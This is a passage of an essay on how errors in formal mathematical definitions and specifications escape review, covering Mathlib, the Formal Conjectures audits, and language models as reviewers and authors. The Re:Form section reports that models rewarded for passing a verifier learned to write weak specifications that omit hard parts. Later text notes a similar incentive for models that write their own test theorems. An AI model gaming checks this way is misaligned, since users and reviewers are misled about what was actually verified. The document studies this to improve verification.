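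The theorem is useful only if these properties describe what the user wants. Suppose a hospital sorts patients by urgency, and two patients are equally urgent. If the specification requires only that the sorted list contain the same patients in order of urgency, either of the two can come first, even if the hospital wants to treat the earlier arrival first. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) explains that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches what its user intends, because people express their intentions informally. So someone at the hospital has to notice that the specification omits the order of arrival.

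## How well review catches wrong definitions

Shared libraries depend on reviewers to notice omissions like this one. When someone proposes a new definition for Mathlib, other contributors discuss it in public before a maintainer accepts it. Kudryashov was reviewing a proposed change when he noticed that `AnalyticOn` followed a different convention from `ContinuousOn`. But maintainers had accepted the definition that counted a Koch snowflake as a smooth manifold, and it stayed in Mathlib for years.

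### What trial proofs weed out

Contributors usually try out a definition before they propose it. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (Gusakov, Nelson and Watt, 2025) describes a cycle in which people write a definition, prove standard theorems about it, and rewrite it if the proofs become too awkward. While preparing the survey, Gusakov asked Lean users for examples (*Refining definitions for formalization*, 2025), hoping to develop a kind of rule set. The finished survey offers only general advice, such as not committing to a definition too early, because people learn what works mostly from experience.

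One of its case studies is the continuous functional calculus, a way to apply an ordinary function, such as the square root, to a matrix or a similar object. If a matrix is normal, meaning that it commutes with its conjugate transpose, you can apply the function to each of its eigenvalues. Anatole Dedecker and Jireh Loreaux first wrote a definition that was mathematically correct but accepted only functions defined on exactly the eigenvalues of the given matrix. This made it hard even to state that applying f and then g equals applying their composition, because applying f gives a new matrix with new eigenvalues, so g has to be a different type of function from f.

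Their next version accepts any function on the complex numbers and returns 0 if the matrix isn't normal or the function isn't continuous on the eigenvalues. The law about f and g now fits on one line, but users have to watch for the new default value. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) is not normal, so applying the function x + 1 to it gives 0, whereas adding the identity matrix to it gives the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Gusakov and colleagues think the convenience outweighs the loss, because users can still derive the missing facts as separate theorems. That is reasonable for people writing proofs, but someone who reads the definition in a specification also has to check that the matrix is normal.

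Trial proofs are good at exposing awkward definitions, because awkward definitions slow down everyone who uses them. But trial proofs expose a wrong definition only if it makes a standard theorem fail. If a definition of "group" leaves out some groups, theorems about all groups become easier to prove, so nobody notices the error until someone tries to prove that a familiar example is a group.

Patrick Massot replied to Gusakov that Lean ordinarily forces people to clean up their definitions, which end up nicer than the ones on paper. This is probably true of many definitions, but the old definition of a manifold was wrong and still convenient enough to support years of proofs. Nearly all of those proofs still worked after the repair, so writing them had done little to test the part that was wrong.

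### Errors that got past reviewers

The best figures on what reviewers miss come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind and outside contributors. Of these, 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are problems mathematicians have solved. The rest are mostly tests and basic facts about definitions.

Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics has to review every contribution. Six experts, including Buzzard, Commelin and van Doorn, also audited the general setup and the initial problems before the first release in May 2025. The project asks contributors to prove small test theorems about any new definition. Definitions and results missing from Mathlib go in a separate directory of 251 files, and contributors propose them to Mathlib later. Problems can therefore use a definition before Mathlib's reviewers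 have seen it.

Contributors have nevertheless found and fixed 291 errors. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them into three levels, according to where the error arose:

| Level | What is wrong | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | the informal statement is clear and correct, but the Lean version differs from it | 252 |
| Underspecified | the informal statement is correct but leaves out details | 23 |
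| Source | the informal statement is not what its author intended | 16 |

One of the translation errors was in a definition about groups. Choose finitely many elements that generate a group, and count the elements that are products of at most n of them or their inverses. The group has polynomial growth if this count is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The Lean definition put it like this:

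`∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d`

The definition allowed n to be 0. The count is then 1, because the empty product is the identity element, but the bound C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. If d is 0, the count never exceeds C, so the group must be finite. The definition therefore excluded every infinite group, even the integers, where the count is only 2n + 1. The corrected version begins with `∀ n > 0`.

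All finite groups met the faulty definition, so testing it on a few small groups would not have exposed the error. Gromov proved that every finitely generated group of polynomial growth has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. The faulty definition would have made this half of his famous theorem trivial, because in a finite group the subgroup that contains only the identity already qualifies.

One underspecified problem comes from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The question is whether two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, must have a composite number among their sums a + b. Green meant sufficiently large N, as a number theorist would assume, but the Lean version included every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

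The 291 errors don't show how many remain, so the project audited 100 statements drawn at random from an early snapshot, excluding open problems. At least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of these had slightly different meanings but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

This is close to the random sample that the software studies lacked. Even if the audit missed nothing, 14 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 22 percent. The rate for research problems may be higher, because they make up only half of the sample and *Formal Conjectures* doesn't report which half the errors were in. At 14 percent, a collection of 7,559 statements would contain about 1,060 unfaithful ones, although the collection has grown and changed since the snapshot.

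### What a program can find

The program that Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran on five benchmarks warns about default values, looks for hypotheses that contradict each other, and tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, to find a counterexample. A contradiction or counterexample proves that the statement is defective.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 141 |
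| miniF2F | up to 488 | 0 to 13, depending on the version |
| ProofNet | 371 | 5, or 1 in a corrected version |
| ProverBench | 325 | 208, including 199 stray axioms |
| CombiBench | 100 | 1 |

Apart from the axioms, the program proved fewer than three defects per 100 problems in every benchmark. That is much lower than 14 percent, but it doesn't mean these benchmarks are more accurate. A program of this kind could have caught at most six of the 14 unfaithful statements in the other audit: the four that were impossible to prove and perhaps two that had trivial proofs. The others were ordinary, provable statements with the wrong meaning, which only a comparison with the source could reveal.

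Neither audit separates wrong definitions from errors elsewhere in a statement, so the share due to definitions is unknown.

### Proofs that come too easily

Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof runs on new submissions to the collection and regularly tries to prove or disprove the existing statements. People inspect the results, and if a proof exploits an error, they revise the statement and the provers try again. *Formal Conjectures* reports that these inspections mainly reveal errors in the statements, but doesn't report how many of the 291 errors were found this way.

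Problem 918 in the collection of Paul Erdős's problems is a confirmed case. It concerns infinite graphs. ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the next two infinite sizes. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that neighbours always differ. In an internal draft, the question was whether a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ can have chromatic number exactly ℵ₀ on every set of ℵ₁ points.

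AlphaProof found a trivial solution. The answer is no, as one can see in a few steps:

1. Suppose there is such a graph, and choose any ℵ₁ of its points. By assumption, ℵ₀ colours are enough for them.
2. If every colour had at most ℵ₀ points, there would be only ℵ₀ points altogether. So some colour has ℵ₁ points.
3. No two points of that colour are neighbours, so one colour is enough for them.
4. These ℵ₁ points therefore have chromatic number 1 instead of ℵ₀, which contradicts the assumption.

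In 1968, Erdős and András Hajnal asked for a chromatic number of at most ℵ₀. This argument doesn't work for that question, because a chromatic number of 1 is allowed. A 1969 paper by Erdős left out "at most". The Lean draft faithfully translated the wrong question, so a reviewer who compared it only with the later wording would have approved it.

An easy proof is strong evidence of an error only as long as provers rarely solve real open problems. Suppose five of 100 statements contain an error that makes them easy. If a prover solves those five and one other, five of its six proofs expose errors, but if it solves 13 others, only five of its 18 proofs do. Provers are solving more real open problems. In a fixed set of 100 open problems from the collection, 13 have received formal proofs since the project first released the set. The project therefore has someone check the statement whenever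 a result on an open problem comes in.

People may disagree about what an easy proof shows. In 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved Erdős Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't use it. Both accounts could be right if the problem was already weaker than Erdős intended before anyone translated it into Lean.

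Errors that make a problem harder are less noticeable, because a prover's failure on an impossible statement looks the same as its failure on a difficult one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written, and two provers solved none of them. After the problems were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Someone who saw only the original scores would have had no reason to suspect the statements, so it helps that AlphaProof also attempts disproofs.

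### Language models as reviewers

Language models can compare a formal statement with its informal source, unlike programs that only look for contradictions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems whose errors were known from earlier corrections and reports. They asked each model six questions about each problem, such as whether the Lean version used a wrong definition, which gave 552 judgements per model.

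| Model, with extended reasoning | Errors found | Warnings that were right | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 24% | 55% |

Together, these figures imply that Claude raised a false alarm in roughly a third of the cases with no such error, and GPT-5.2 in about half.

The models did best at recognizing wrong definitions and, after that, missing or incorrect conditions. One exercise in ProofNet is to prove that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime, so it allows p = 1, for which the subgroup contains only the identity and is always normal. Such an omission is easy to spot next to the original text. The models were much worse at noticing mistranslations that change the logical structure.

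Errors were far more common in the 92 problems than they should be in a library. Suppose 5 out of 100 library definitions are wrong, and a model checks each with one question, at Claude's detection and false-alarm rates. It would flag about 38 definitions, of which only four would be wrong. The other 62 would contain fewer than one wrong definition on average. The model could therefore save a human reviewer more than half of the reading, but its warnings would usually be false. Using several questions per definition would produce more false alarms. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

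In a smaller test, models had to decide which of 55 warnings from the checking program were justified. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, was right in 83 percent of cases, but accepting every warning would have been right in 76 percent, since 42 were justified. The published counts are also inconsistent, because they list 17 unjustified warnings accepted by another model, DeepSeek-V3, when the set contained only 13.

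Models can repeat the mistakes of the people who instruct them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also put their wrong default value for the logarithm in the instructions, and a model that relied on it would misread any statement that depends on that value.

Most recent contributors to *Formal Conjectures* use AI tools to write statements, and reviewers increasingly use language models to check them. A model that gets a concept wrong when writing a statement may well make the same mistake when reviewing it. Using a model from another company only partly helps, since the two AI agents in the Vero audit found mostly the same defects.

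### Language models as authors

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had language models complete the specifications of 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verifier that also tracks which parts of memory a function may use. The models received the intended behaviour either in words or as formal conditions and had to add whatever VeriFast needed for a proof.

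Only 31.4 percent of the functions passed verification, mostly because the models made mistakes with VeriFast's special rules for memory. When the researchers read the conditions on inputs and results, they found that 92 percent still described the intended behaviour. The remaining 8 percent are more worrying than the failed proofs, because a user sees when a proof fails but has to read a condition to discover that its meaning has changed. The 92 percent may overstate how well the models write definitions, because in some of the tests they already had the formal conditions and only needed to leave them intact.

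Training can make this worse. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs and rewarded them for each specification that passed the verifier. The models learned to leave out whatever was hard to prove, so more and more specifications passed while their quality kept falling. The programs were fixed, and the verifier checked only whether each program met its specification, so a specification that was too weak still passed. For a program that computes absolute values, for example, "the result is at least 0" would pass, although it would also fit a program that always returns 0.

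Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Such a specification must allow every input that the reference allows, and for those inputs its guarantee about the result must imply the reference's guarantee. Dafny can check both conditions automatically. With this reward, the quality stopped falling, but slightly fewer specifications passed the verifier.

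On 300 programs of a new and harder kind, the largest model wrote a specification that passed the verifier in 14.0 percent of cases. In 7.7 percent of cases, the specification also proved at least as strong as the reference. So nearly half of the specifications that passed had not been shown to be as strong as the reference. An AI model had written the references too, so even meeting that standard doesn't establish that a specification captures what a person would want.

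This method could help library reviewers who have a trusted reference to compare with, but a new definition usually has none. If a model writes both the definition and the theorems meant to test it, and its only goal is to get them accepted, it has the same incentive to choose a definition that makes the theorems easy to prove.

### From benchmark problems to library definitions

These error rates don't apply directly to Mathlib. Other work doesn't usually build on a benchmark problem, and often nobody has proved it. Only 42 percent of the solved research problems in *Formal Conjectures* have a known formal proof. A widely used Mathlib definition appears in many proofs, some of which would fail if the definition lacked an expected property. If a definition of polynomial growth excluded the integers, people would probably correct it soon after they began to use it for infinite groups. This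 is a reason to expect fewer errors in well-used library definitions than in benchmark problems.

Other differences make library definitions harder to review. A reviewer can compare a benchmark problem with the text it came from, but a library definition is often deliberately more general than any textbook's, as the one for manifolds was. Many of the definition's uses may also be too similar to each other to reveal an error, as with the proofs about Amazon's byte buffers. A wrong definition can affect every theorem that mentions it, whereas an unfaithful benchmark problem usually misleads only people interested in that problem, so a library could mislead more people than a benchmark even with a much lower error rate.

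Some benchmark statements are reused in later work. When OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force can break down in finite time, its Lean proof used the statement from *Formal Conjectures*, changing only imports, labels, names and notation. The collection's existing statements were also used to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. Like Mathlib's zeta function, these statements existed before the proofs that rely on them. They could still contain honest mistakes, so anyone who relies on the results has to read the statements and the definitions behind them.
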